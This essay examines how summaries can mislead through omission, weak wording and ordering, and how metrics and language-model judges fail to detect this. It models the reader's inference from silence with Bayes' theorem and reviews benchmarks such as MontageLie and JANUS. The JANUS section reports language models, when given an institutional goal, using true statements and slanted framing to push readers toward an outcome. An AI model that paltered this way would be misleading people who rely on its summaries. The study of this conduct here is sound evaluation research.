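Hearers expect speakers to follow these maxims, so they draw conclusions from weak wording and from what is left out. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy, and praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance at tutorials. The teacher must know more than that, and a cooperative writer would have mentioned any talent for philosophy, so the reader concludes that the pupil has none.

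Weak wording produces a scalar implicature. If a summary reads "Some patients on the high dose felt sick" when all 30 did, readers will take "some" to mean "not all", because a writer who knew that all of them felt sick would normally have written "all". John Stuart Mill described this inference in 1867, in a passage quoted in *Saying, meaning, and implicating*. Someone who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker did not see them all, but only if the speaker must have known whether there were others. Readers can usually assume that the writer of a summary has such knowledge, because the writer has the whole source. An unnecessary "may", as in "drug X may cut strokes", similarly suggests that the writer has doubts.

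Readers also draw inferences from silence. Swanson (2016), in *Omissive Implicature*, argues that leaving something unsaid can convey that the speaker lacked sufficient reason to say it, whereas Grice's definition of implicature covers only what people convey *by* saying something. In the case of A, the reader must also assume that a serious side effect would have been reason enough to mention it. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, distinguishes this kind of silence from saying nothing at all. A patient would infer nothing about side effects from a blank page, but A reports the trial's results and so gives the impression of covering what matters.

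The order of clauses can suggest time and cause. *Conversational Implicatures* (Unger and Buschmeier, 2025) illustrates Grice's point with the sentences "John ran to the edge of the cliff and jumped" and "John jumped and ran to the edge of the cliff". In logic, "p and q" is equivalent to "q and p", but a reader of the first sentence fears for John's life. Similarly, if a patient's kidneys failed on Monday and she started drug X on Tuesday, the summary "She started drug X and her kidneys failed" makes the drug look like the cause.

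A standard that judges only literal meaning excludes all three inferences, because a writer can cancel each of them without contradiction. "Some patients felt sick. In fact, all of them did" is coherent, but "Some patients felt sick. In fact, none of them did" is not. "Not all" is therefore no part of what "some" literally means, and a source in which all the patients felt sick entails that some did. The writer of A could add that the trial also found serious bleeding, and the writer of the kidney summary could add that the kidneys failed first. (Some linguists do treat the order of events as part of the literal content. On their view, a perfect checker should reject the kidney summary.)

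Implicatures also depend on premises that the text does not contain. In another example from Unger and Buschmeier, Peter offers Mary coffee, and she replies that she doesn't want energizing drinks at this time of day. Working out who is speaking and what time it is gives the explicature, which is all the formal AIS test covers. To understand that Mary is refusing, Peter must add the premise that coffee is an energizing drink. The corresponding premise for A, that its writer would have mentioned a serious harm, appears in neither A nor the trial report.

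### How much a reader learns from silence

In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) model the inference from silence mathematically. Weak praise can lower a reader's opinion of someone, even though evidence in a person's favour should never count against them. They argue that this happens because the reader also treats the missing praise as evidence.

The same reasoning applies to a drug. Let $h$ be the hypothesis that the drug has a serious harm, and $n$ the event that the summary mentions none. By Bayes' theorem,

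$$P(h \mid n) = \frac{P(h)\,P(n \mid h)}{P(h)\,P(n \mid h) + P(\neg h)\,P(n \mid \neg h)}$$

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance of a serious harm. The reader expects a summary to mention such a harm 90% of the time if it exists, and never to mention one that doesn't exist. So $P(n \mid h)$ is 0.1 and $P(n \mid \neg h)$ is 1. After reading a summary that mentions no harm, the reader should put the chance at

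$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.73} \approx 0.04$$

The reader of summary A is now about 96% sure that drug X causes no serious harm, although the trial report describes one. The reader reasoned correctly, and the source entails every sentence of the summary.

The result depends heavily on how often the reader expects a summary to mention a real harm:

| Expected chance of a mention | Chance of a serious harm after silence |
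|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

A reader who overestimates how much summaries report will therefore be too confident that an unmentioned harm is absent. In tests by Du and colleagues, clinical summaries omitted about half of the tracked findings. If a summarizer also mentions serious harms only half the time, the chance of a serious harm when the summary mentions none is 18%, more than four times what the trusting reader believes.

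Harris and colleagues compare the extreme case to a railway timetable. A timetable is supposed to list every stop, so if Oxford is missing, readers can conclude that the train does not stop there. Summaries are never complete, but readers may assume that they cover certain subjects completely, such as serious side effects.

To test their account, Harris and colleagues gave 95 undergraduates a fictional application to study mathematics and asked how strongly they favoured accepting the applicant, James. The students then read that James was punctual and tried to look smart. Their ratings fell when this came from the teacher who had taught James mathematics throughout the course, but did not reliably change when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. The remark about punctuality raised the ratings when the teacher had first praised James's mathematical ability.

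The students also estimated how likely the referee was to mention James's ability if James had it and if he lacked it. Ratings calculated from these estimates correlated with the students' actual ratings at 0.43, so the formula partly describes how people make these judgments. Reference letters are a special case, because readers know that referees avoid criticism. But if the result carries over to summaries, an omission will mislead readers more when they consider the summarizer thorough and well informed.

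### Lying, misleading and half-truths

Philosophers have long distinguished misleading from lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted definition of lying as making a statement that one believes false, intending the person addressed to believe it. Under this definition, staying silent is not a lie, and neither is a true statement meant to deceive, which some philosophers call a palter. In a standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before.

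Paltering exploits the fact that people usually infer what a speaker means without noticing that they are doing it. John assumes that Mary is answering his question. Her reply answers it only if her former boyfriend was too ill to see anyone, so John infers that he was.

Not everyone accepts the distinction. Some philosophers count any statement intended to deceive as a lie, even a true one, and others say lying can include withholding information. Entailment metrics in effect use a narrower definition of lying, because they penalize a summary only for what it states.

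Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews attempts to define dishonesty in modal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for notions such as belief and intention. Here $C_{ij}p$ means that speaker $i$ communicates $p$ to hearer $j$, $B_i p$ means that $i$ believes $p$, and $I_i p$ means that $i$ intends to make $p$ true. A lie is then

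$$C_{ij}p \wedge B_i \neg p \wedge I_i B_j p$$

In words, the speaker communicates $p$, believes $p$ false and intends the hearer to believe it.

Heidenreich describes a half-truth as a special case of deception in which the evidence is a true statement. Deception, unlike lying, has to succeed. One way to write this description in the same notation is

$$C_{ij}p \wedge p \wedge B_i p \wedge B_i \neg q \wedge I_i B_j q \wedge B_j q$$

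with the added condition that hearing $p$ is the hearer's reason for believing $q$. For example, an estate agent might truthfully remark that a floor is shining brightly ($p$) so that a buyer will believe it is of high quality ($q$). In summary A, $p$ is the benefit in men and $q$ is the claim that the drug has no serious harm. An entailment checker tests $p$ against the source and finds that it is supported. It never tests $q$, because $q$ is not in the summary.

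The intention term, $I_i B_j q$, is hard to apply to a summarization program, and a human editor might leave out the bleeding through carelessness. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs, whereas *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes Ellin's view that deception can be inadvertent. This dispute matters for assigning blame but makes little difference to evaluation, since the reader of A forms the same false belief whether or not the omission was intentional.

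### Do models draw these inferences?

In principle, an NLI model could be stricter than logic requires and reject a summary because of what it implies. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, tested whether models of that period did so. Their test set, IMPPRES, has more than 25,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The pairs for scalar implicature have two labels, one for a strictly literal reader and one for a reader who draws the implicature:

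| First sentence | Second sentence | Literal label | Label with implicature |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | neutral | entailment |
| some | all | neutral | contradiction |
| all | some | entailment | contradiction |
| none | not all | entailment | contradiction |

A summary that weakens "all patients felt sick" to "some patients felt sick" corresponds to the third row.

On pairs with "some" and "all", a BERT model trained on a standard NLI dataset gave the label that fits the implicature 55% of the time and the literal label 36%. It gave the implicature label less often when "some" was in the second sentence, where a metric puts the summary. A metric built on such a model would not apply either standard consistently.

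The model would be worse at catching exaggeration on other scales, because it treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms, and did the same with "or" and "and". A checker of this kind could therefore pass a summary that called a treatment excellent when the source called it good, which is an error even by the literal standard.

The training data contained few clear examples of implicature. Three experts examined 200 pairs from the dataset, and at least two of them agreed on an implicature in only three pairs.

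For more recent models, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, built a set of 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up that cancels or weakens it. In one example, Bo asks whether Aya needs help. Aya says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could buy them. She then adds that they must have gotten around to it by now. The models had to judge whether the implied statement was true, before and after the follow-up. People rated how likely it was on a seven-point scale. The table gives the share of implicatures recognized before any follow-up:

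| Type of implicature | Items | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" suggesting "not all" | 46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Implied causes in newspaper articles | 31 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Short constructed exchanges | 144 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Real conversations | 50 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The newspaper items are the most similar to summaries. On those, the best model did as well as people, though its lead was about one item. On real conversations, only one of the main models compared did better than chance.

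The perfect score for "some" is less impressive than it looks, because two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, judged every "not all" statement true even without seeing the sentence with "some" or its context. They may have found such statements plausible because claims about "all" of something are rarely true.

Recognizing that a follow-up cancels an implicature was easier. On real conversations, the best model lowered its confidence in 84% of cases, compared with 92% for people. But it both recognized the implicature and responded to its cancellation in only 40% of cases, compared with 72% for people. GPT-5.4 kept its original judgment 96% of the time when the follow-up was irrelevant, but passed this combined test only 32% of the time. Newer models may do better. The scores for people come from a rating scale instead of a true-or-false question, so small differences between people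 and models mean little.

### Should a metric check what a summary implies?

A metric could also check implicatures against the source, which seems desirable if readers act on them. It would reject "Some patients felt sick" when all of them did, and it would reject A for implying that there was no serious bleeding. There are three serious objections to such a metric.

Writers can cancel implicatures, often in a later sentence. If a metric checked "Some patients felt sick" on its own for the implicature that not all did, it would wrongly penalize a summary that later said all of them had. Splitting a summary into atomic claims would regularly cause this mistake.

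Implicatures also vary with the reader and the purpose. Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, give the example of the answer "Some students passed the exam". This implies that some failed if the question was whether *all* students passed, but need not if the question was whether *any* did. A summary usually answers no explicit question, so a checker would have to guess which one the reader has in mind. Some implicatures are also much weaker than others, and there is no obvious point at which a checker should stop. From Mary's remark about energizing drinks, Peter can be confident that she doesn't want coffee, fairly confident that she doesn't want cola, and less sure about peppermint tea.

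The most damaging objection is that this reasoning also predicts implications that nobody draws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a problem for Grice's theory itself. "Some athletes smoke" suggests "not all athletes smoke" because the speaker could have made the stronger claim and didn't. But the speaker could also have said that *several* athletes smoke, and nobody concludes that this is false. A theory of implicature therefore has to explain which unused alternatives listeners take to be false.

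With silence the problem is extreme. Let $F$ be the set of facts in the source and $S$ the subset that the summary states. A checker that treated every omission as a denial would add to the summary

$$\{\neg f : f \in F \setminus S\}$$

The source contradicts every statement in this set, so the summary would pass only if it left nothing out. The checker would reject A for omitting the bleeding, but it would also reject a careful summary for omitting that the trial had 412 participants.

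Language models may help to identify the relevant alternatives. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, used them as components in models of how people interpret language. The language models were good at suggesting alternatives that a speaker might have used, but they were better at intuitive assessments of those alternatives than at formal ones. A metric needs to both suggest and assess alternatives, and it also needs to take the summary's purpose into account.

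Evaluators can best answer these objections by measuring what readers believe after reading the whole summary, instead of checking every implicature. An evaluator would choose a reader, a purpose and a few questions relevant to that purpose, such as "Does drug X have a serious harm?" One group would answer after reading the source and another after reading the summary. A large difference between their answers would mean that the summary misleads on that question, whether because it omits information, words it too weakly or presents it in a misleading order.

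Suppose readers of the trial report put the chance of a serious harm at 90% and readers of A put it at 4%, a gap of 86 percentage points. Omitting the number of participants creates no such gap on any question that matters to a patient, because nobody who reads A concludes that the trial did *not* have 412 participants. In terms of the formula, silence misleads only when readers expect a mention much more often if the fact is true than if it is false. So the objection that the checker would reject every summary fails. Cancellation is no longer a problem either, because readers answer only after finishing the summary.

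The score still depends on the reader and purpose, as it does for coverage metrics, because choosing different questions changes it. Lee and colleagues similarly compared decisions based on company filings with decisions based on summaries, although their readers were language models.

A summary could also score better on a measure of belief by disclosing what it omits. Suppose the writer of A adds "This summary does not cover side effects." The reader then no longer infers anything from A's silence about them, so the reader's estimate stays at 30% instead of falling to 4%. Coverage does not change, because the summary still omits the bleeding. An entailment metric would probably give A a lower score, because no trial report states what a later summary covers. If A's first sentence scores 0.97 and the warning scores 0.05, the mean falls to 0.51.

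Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers will want to replace them with language models. The results for "some" suggest first asking the model the same questions without either text, as a precaution. If adding the summary barely changes its answers, they reflect its prior assumptions about drugs and are weak evidence about the summary.

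## Language-model judges and the human labels they are tested on

Developers already use language models to judge faithfulness, and such a judge needs no special training. A developer writes a prompt containing instructions, the source and the summary, and the model replies with 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful, sometimes with an explanation. To get a score instead of a verdict, a program can read the raw values $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ that the model computes for the two replies and turn them into a probability:

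$$P(\text{faithful}) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_0} + e^{\ell_1}}$$

A large model can read the whole source at once, so it is more likely than SummaC to connect a claim with a caveat ten pages later. Whether it rejects summary A, which omits the bleeding, depends on the instructions in the prompt.

### Prompts that define faithfulness as entailment

In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) publish a prompt that instructs the model to call a summary consistent if the document entails it. The model has to check the sentences one by one, and a single error makes the whole summary inconsistent. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) give their judges one summary sentence at a time, and the judges decide whether the source directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it.

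A good model should reject B under either prompt, but both prompts require even the most capable model to pass A and D. Showing the judge the full summary, as Koupaee and colleagues do, doesn't change the result for D if the judge is still asked whether each sentence is true to the source.

### Debate between several judges

Koupaee and colleagues noticed that a model will often accept a faulty summary but find the error once told that the summary is unfaithful. They therefore designed a debate in which four copies of Llama 3 70B read the document and the summary. A program assigns two copies the position that the summary is faithful and the other two the opposite position, regardless of which is correct. The copies then argue for up to three rounds. If they still disagree, further copies read the arguments in different orders and decide by majority vote. Another version runs three separate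 debates and takes the majority verdict.

One test used 266 summaries of meetings, of which human annotators had judged 98 unfaithful and 168 faithful. Converted from percentages into counts, these are the results:

| Method | Unfaithful summaries missed (of 98) | Faithful summaries rejected (of 168) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 56 | 11 |
| Debate without assigned beliefs | 57 | 6 |
| Debate with assigned beliefs | 26 | 42 |
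| Three debates with assigned beliefs | 32 | 21 |

Debate helped only when the program assigned the beliefs. One such debate found 30 more errors than a single judge but also raised 31 more false alarms. Three debates kept most of the gain with half as many false alarms.

However, the debate did not widen the definition of an error. The debaters received 13 rules. Under one rule, omitting details, even crucial ones, does not make a summary inconsistent. Under another, a summary does not imply that its facts are the only ones in the source, so debaters who follow it ignore the inference that misleads readers of A.

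These rules came partly from human labels. In a preparatory phase, debaters judged summaries that people had already labelled, and the debaters stated the rules they were using. Koupaee and colleagues kept a rule if it led to the same verdict as the human label and reversed it otherwise. One rule that led to wrong verdicts was that a summary should provide the crucial information about the document's main topic.

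They also suggest that some false alarms arose from debaters' superficial objections to "lack of context" or "omission of details". Some of these objections may have been superficial, but others may have identified summaries that would mislead readers. Nobody checked whether the missing details would have changed a reader's conclusion.

### Checklists and separate scales

The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* covers more than entailment. It has 30 questions, six on each of five topics, and the judge answers each on a scale from 1 to 10. One question is whether the summary omits a critical condition, limitation or exception that changes the interpretation. Others cover dropped hedges, exaggerated scope, and whether the summary reflects the relative prominence of the key points. A judge that answered all of these well could object to A, B and D.

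Those objections can get lost when a program averages the six answers on each topic and a small neural network turns the five averages into a verdict. Changing one answer by the maximum of nine points moves its topic's average by only 1.5 points. Every topic has at least one question about overstated certainty, so a dropped hedge can affect all five averages, but prominence and omitted conditions have only one question each. The network also learns from human labels how much each topic should count, so nothing in its training pushes it to penalize misleading emphasis unless the labelers did.

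With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the checklist raised balanced accuracy on news summaries in eight languages to 74.9%, from 70.1% with a plain prompt. With gpt-oss-120b, the gain was less than one point. The study reports only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the wider questions caught any dropped hedges or omitted conditions, or how many false alarms they caused.

A judge can also rate the whole summary on several scales. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people and five language models separately rated informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and then ranked the summaries overall. Both groups preferred human-written summaries to those by recent models in most comparisons (66% to 90% for people and 70% to 95% for the model judges). The human-written summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but people rated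 summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as more coherent. Liu and colleagues argue that fluent writing can hide poor coverage when judges give only an overall preference. With separate scales, a missing fact can lower the informativeness rating without any change to the definition of faithfulness, though none of the four scales measures emphasis.

### What annotators of the standard collections had to mark

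Developers usually choose between metrics by comparing their scores with human labels. The best-known test collections, including SummaC, TRUE and LLM-AggreFact, combine older datasets whose annotators had different tasks, and reduce their answers to a yes-or-no label. Zhang and colleagues list the conversion rules for many of these datasets:

| Dataset | What annotators did | When the label is "faithful" |
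|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Rated the consistency of the whole summary from 1 to 5 | Every annotator gave a 5 |
| FRANK | Marked detailed types of factual error | Most annotators marked no error |
| CLIFF | Marked words that contradict the source or go beyond it | Nobody marked any words |
| TofuEval | Judged each sentence | Every sentence is consistent |
| RAGTruth | Marked hallucinated passages | The claim contains no hallucination |
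| Polytope | Marked many types of error and their severity | No error from a selected list |

Nearly all of these rules depend on whether the source supports what the text says. Polytope is an exception because the SummaC benchmark originally counted omissions in that dataset as inconsistencies. SummEval's raters could penalize a poor choice of content on the separate relevance scale, but the conversion uses only the consistency scale. None of the rules mentions order or emphasis.

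Agreement with such labels therefore doesn't show that a metric can detect these errors. Suppose a collection contained a hundred summaries like A, all correctly labelled faithful under its rules. A metric that passed them all would agree with every label, while one that rejected them for omitting the bleeding would agree with none.

Annotators can label omissions if they have a list of what should be there. For the benchmark MSumBench, *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had annotators check each summary sentence for errors and, in a separate task, decide whether the summary sentences expressed each key fact on a list. Agreement was 0.58 on errors and 0.79 on key facts, where 1 is perfect. Both figures may be somewhat high, because annotators saw a language model's suggested answer in both tasks. GPT-4o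 wrote the list of key facts, so the 0.79 doesn't measure whether people would agree on which facts belong there.

### Ambiguity as a separate label

Koupaee and colleagues argue that some summaries have no single correct label. They call a summary ambiguous if two reasonable readings of it lead to opposite verdicts when compared with the source. In one example, the summary says Angela Merkel made a remark after "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is faithful if this phrase means that her remark followed both Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit itself, but unfaithful if it means that Trump commented on both subjects.

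Professional linguists labeled 770 summary sentences as ambiguous or not, adding to the existing faithfulness labels. Their agreement was about 0.40. Two experts then reviewed the labels and made the final decisions, which left 131 sentences marked as ambiguous and raised agreement to about 0.73. The 0.40 figure is the better guide to how often people agree independently.

The linguists could choose from 16 causes of ambiguity. The most common were common-sense inference (30 cases), logical deduction (29) and the merging of separate pieces of information (28). Decontextualization, with 14 cases, covers summaries that present a hypothetical scenario as fact, drop important qualifications or omit key background.

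Some of these summaries seem wrong rather than ambiguous. One source says there is good evidence that medical cannabis helps with chronic pain and some other conditions, but little or none that it helps with conditions such as depression and epilepsy. The summary says that people rely on the drug for medical reasons, but that there is "limited or no convincing evidence that it works". Koupaee and colleagues give this as an example of ambiguity arising from context, because the phrase can be traced to what the source says about depression and epilepsy. But the summary doesn't limit the claim to those conditions, and most readers would take it to be about medical cannabis in general.

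Koupaee and colleagues recommend removing ambiguous summaries before testing a metric. Removing them brought the judges' verdicts closer to the human labels. But it would also remove many decontextualization errors from the test, which then couldn't measure whether a metric catches those errors.

### Averaging bias in human labels

Annotators may also miss errors that their instructions do cover. Under the usual rule, one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues tested whether human labels follow this rule by having five open-weight language models judge each sentence separately. If a summary has $M$ sentences and a judge gives sentence $i$ the verdict $\hat{S}_i$ (1 or 0), there are two obvious ways to combine the verdicts:

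$$A = \min_i \hat{S}_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad B = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{S}_i$$

If both the annotators and the judge were perfect, the human label would equal the minimum, $A$, and the correlation between them would be 1. The correlation with the mean, $B$, would be lower, about 0.89 for three-sentence summaries in which each sentence has an 80% chance of being faithful. So if the labels correlate with the mean at least as strongly as with the minimum, the annotators probably did not apply the strict rule. This test works only if the judge is fairly accurate, because wrongly marking one sentence as unfaithful is enough to change the minimum from 1 to 0.

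The correlations below are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five judges overall. AggreFact-CNN contains news summaries, AggreFact-Other is mostly answers to questions, and DiverSumm has longer summaries of reports, papers and meetings.

| Collection | Texts | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges for which the mean was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
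| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that human labels behave more like an average over a text's sentences, and call this averaging bias. The two datasets with the clearest results are weak evidence for it. HaluEval treats the original reference summaries as faithful and versions that ChatGPT distorted as unfaithful, without any annotator judging them. In AggreFact-Other, more than half of a sample of sentences were fragments or too unclear to judge. For two of the judges, its labels correlated even better with the maximum than with the average, though the maximum is an absurd rule that passes a text if any one of its sentences is faithful.

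The differences on AggreFact-CNN are tiny, and the judges may not be accurate enough for the test. Their estimated error rates of 12% to 16% are below the limit of 17.5%, but the confidence intervals have upper bounds of 22% to 26%. The paper's main text reports these intervals as below the limit, which contradicts its detailed table.

Direct checks of the labels are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues looked for texts that were labelled faithful but had at least one sentence that all five judges rejected. Such texts made up 2% of those labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm and 40% in AggreFact-Other. A human reviewer checked a sample of 51 rejected sentences from these three collections and found that 37 were unfaithful. So the labels contain errors, but few of the labels on news summaries seem to be affected.

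The same thing happens within sentences. Zhang and colleagues split about 10,000 human-labelled sentences from TofuEval and MSumBench into atomic claims. On both datasets, the human labels followed the mean of each judge's claim verdicts more closely than the minimum. They then reviewed 20 sentences that annotators had passed but in which all five judges had rejected at least one claim, and confirmed an error in nine.

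Four of those nine errors involved a lost condition or too much certainty. One sentence presented drug concentrations as generally valid when the source limited them to two laboratory systems. Another reported a proposal as a settled decision. A third called a vote unanimous when the source said only that "the ayes have it". The fourth said the United States might take military action whatever the outcome of some meetings, although the source said another attempt at inspections would come first. These errors resemble those in B, and people who could see the source had passed all four. The review did not confirm the error in the other 11 sentences, so five judges can unanimously flag a sentence that is correct.

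The labels may reflect missed errors rather than "averaging". Suppose an annotator means to be strict but notices each unfaithful sentence only half the time. They will pass half of the summaries with one unfaithful sentence but only an eighth of those with three. The labels will then follow the share of faithful sentences even though the annotator never weighed faithful sentences against unfaithful ones. Missed errors are a plausible explanation for AggreFact-CNN, where only the 399 summaries from SummEval have labels based on an overall rating. The others come from datasets in which annotators marked individual errors.

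Either explanation affects how to read a metric's agreement with human labels. If a ten-sentence summary has nine sentences that score 1 and one like B that scores 0, its mean score is 0.9 and its minimum is 0. If the annotators overlooked the lost qualifiers and labelled the summary faithful, the mean will agree with their label better than the minimum will. A ranking by agreement could therefore favour SummaC and AlignScore, which average their sentence scores, over a stricter metric that scores this summary correctly.

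### Do wider instructions find more errors?

None of these studies compares a narrow prompt with a wider one on summaries with known omissions or misleading emphasis. The debate found more errors, but only of the kinds its rules allowed. The checklist has better questions, although its overall accuracy doesn't show how well the judge answers them.

Broader or more lenient instructions can produce more complaints, as Fox and colleagues found when they relaxed the instruction for reviewing clinical notes. It is harder to tell how many of the extra complaints are justified, because people also disagree about ambiguity, changes in certainty and which omissions matter. The agreement of 0.79 on key facts suggests that people agree more on whether a summary states a particular fact than on whether it is misleading.

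Researchers could test judges on pairs of summaries to measure both correct rejections and false alarms. One version of the drug-trial summary would omit the bleeding and the other only the number of participants. A useful judge would reject the first and pass the second. Testing both matters because false alarms can outnumber correct rejections when errors are rare. The single debate with assigned beliefs caught 73% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly rejected 25% of faithful ones. If a judge had the same rates for misleading omissions, and 10 in every 100 summaries contained one, it would correctly reject about 7 summaries and wrongly reject about 22.

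## Whether any benchmark measures misleading emphasis

Summary D includes every important fact about the drug trial, but it opens with the benefit, repeats it, and leaves the bleeding until last. A benchmark that tested whether metrics catch this kind of error would need four things:

- True statements only. Otherwise a metric could reject the misleading summaries for ordinary factual errors.
- Control over the facts. A misleading summary and its fair counterpart must state the same facts, or a coverage metric could tell them apart.
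- Labels for the impression left on readers. D misleads only if people come away from it with a false belief, so somebody has to find out what they believe.
- Scores for metrics. Many benchmarks grade only the models that write the texts, which leaves open whether SummaC or MiniCheck would notice anything wrong.

The standard collections of labelled summaries aren't suited to measuring misleading emphasis, because their labels mostly concern whether the source supports the summary. Min and colleagues, for instance, told annotators to count a summary sentence as consistent even if it omitted details. Zhang and colleagues labelled 4.9% of extractive summaries as misleading in some other way. These may include cases of misleading emphasis, but they aren't paired with fair summaries that state the same facts.

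The result for one large group of metrics is predictable without a benchmark. SummaC, AlignScore and FActScore score each sentence or claim separately and take the mean, which does not depend on order. Moving the sentence about bleeding to the top of D would leave these scores unchanged, as long as each sentence still made sense in its new place. Coverage would not change either. Repetition can raise a score. If the sentence about the benefit scores 0.97 and the one about bleeding scores 0.60, their mean is 0.785, and stating the benefit twice raises it to 0.847.

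A benchmark is still necessary for judges that read the whole summary, and for finding out how much emphasis changes what people believe.

### MontageLie: true events in a false order

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested faithfulness metrics on texts made of true statements. Their benchmark, MontageLie, is named after the film technique of rearranging real scenes to tell a new story. In their example, Mike's violence comes first, then the breakup, then Amy's outing with John. Moving the outing to the start makes it look as if Amy provoked the violence.

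They began with human-written summaries of television episodes and literary texts, and used GPT-4o mini to distort them:

1. The model splits a summary into separate events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffles the events by a chosen amount.
3. The model retells the story one event at a time in the new order, under the instruction that each event happens after the ones before it.
4. The model also retells the true and false versions with a different narrative technique, such as flashback.

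The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If $\text{Inv}$ counts these pairs among $n$ events, then

$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{Inv}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours reverses one pair and gives a value of 0.1, while reversing the whole order gives 1. The easiest lies to detect have values of 0.80 to 0.90 and the hardest have values of 0.05 to 0.15. Each of the benchmark's 1,303 instances has four lies, one at each level of difficulty. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. Annotators checked 200 of the lies and found that nearly all kept the core events intact and changed the overall meaning.

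The table gives AUROC in percent, where guessing would score 50:

| Evaluator | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average over four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| SummaC-ZS | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 56.5 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

SummaC-Conv and AlignScore do slightly better than guessing, even though averaging sentence scores ignores their order. Writing style may explain this small advantage, since people wrote the true summaries and a model wrote the false ones. Their scores hardly depend on how much the events were shuffled, which supports this explanation.

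GPT-4o mini scored highest of the judges that read the whole text, at 64.2%. It was a small model even when it was released in July 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

DoveScore, the last row, is the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose. A model splits the summary into event facts, which happen at some time, and descriptive facts, which don't depend on order. It then checks each fact against the source and compares the order of the correct events in the two texts. Let $S_E$ and $S_D$ be the shares of event facts and descriptive facts that are correct, $S_{EO}$ be 1 minus ShuffleD, and $\alpha$ the share of all facts that are events. Then

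$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

The patient in the earlier example had kidney failure on Monday and started drug X on Tuesday. In one summary, she is 70, has diabetes, started drug X and then suffered kidney failure. Each of these four facts is true on its own, so the summary's FActScore would be 1. The only pair of events is in the wrong order, so $S_{EO}$ is 0. Because two of the four facts are events, the DoveScore is 0.5.

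DoveScore is more than eight percentage points ahead of AlignScore but only one point ahead of GPT-4o mini, the model it runs on. On the hardest lies, it does slightly worse than GPT-4o mini alone.

MontageLie's lies also differ from the error in D. A story that presents the outing as happening before the violence makes a false claim about time, so a perfect checker that read the whole text should reject it, even though checkers miss it in practice. D makes no false claim about when anything happened, so DoveScore would have no error to penalize. MontageLie also includes flashback versions, which change the order in which readers learn the facts. D misleads in exactly this way, but the benchmark counts a flashback version as correct if the events still happened in the right order.

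### JANUS: the same facts with and without a goal

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) directly measures order of presentation, space and wording. It draws on research into paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. The benchmark has 160 scenarios from eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In each scenario somebody faces a decision, and the model receives three facts in favour of one option and three against it. GPT-5.5 drafted the facts, and the researchers reviewed all 960.

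The model writes about the same shuffled list twice. One prompt is for a neutral summary to support the decision. The other gives the model a job at an institution that wants a particular outcome, without telling it to mislead anyone. In one example, the model is an enrollment specialist who has to increase the number of families on an insurance plan. In the neutral version, the most a family could pay in a year "is $8,900". As the specialist, the model writes "just $8,900" and calls a rule that excludes most out-of-network care an "emergency safety net".

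Giannouris and colleagues compare the two versions on five measures:

- Selection is the share of favourable facts that the text states minus the share of adverse facts that it states.
- Emphasis compares the amount of text about each side.
- Ordering is the share of pairs, each with one favourable and one adverse fact, in which the favourable fact comes first.
- Specificity is the share of the source's numbers that the text has lost.
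- Framing is the average verdict of a small language model, which gives each statement of a fact 1 if the wording helps the goal, −1 if it hurts the goal and 0 if it does neither.

The emphasis score of a text is

$$\psi_{\text{emp}} = \frac{T^+ - T^-}{T^+ + T^-}$$

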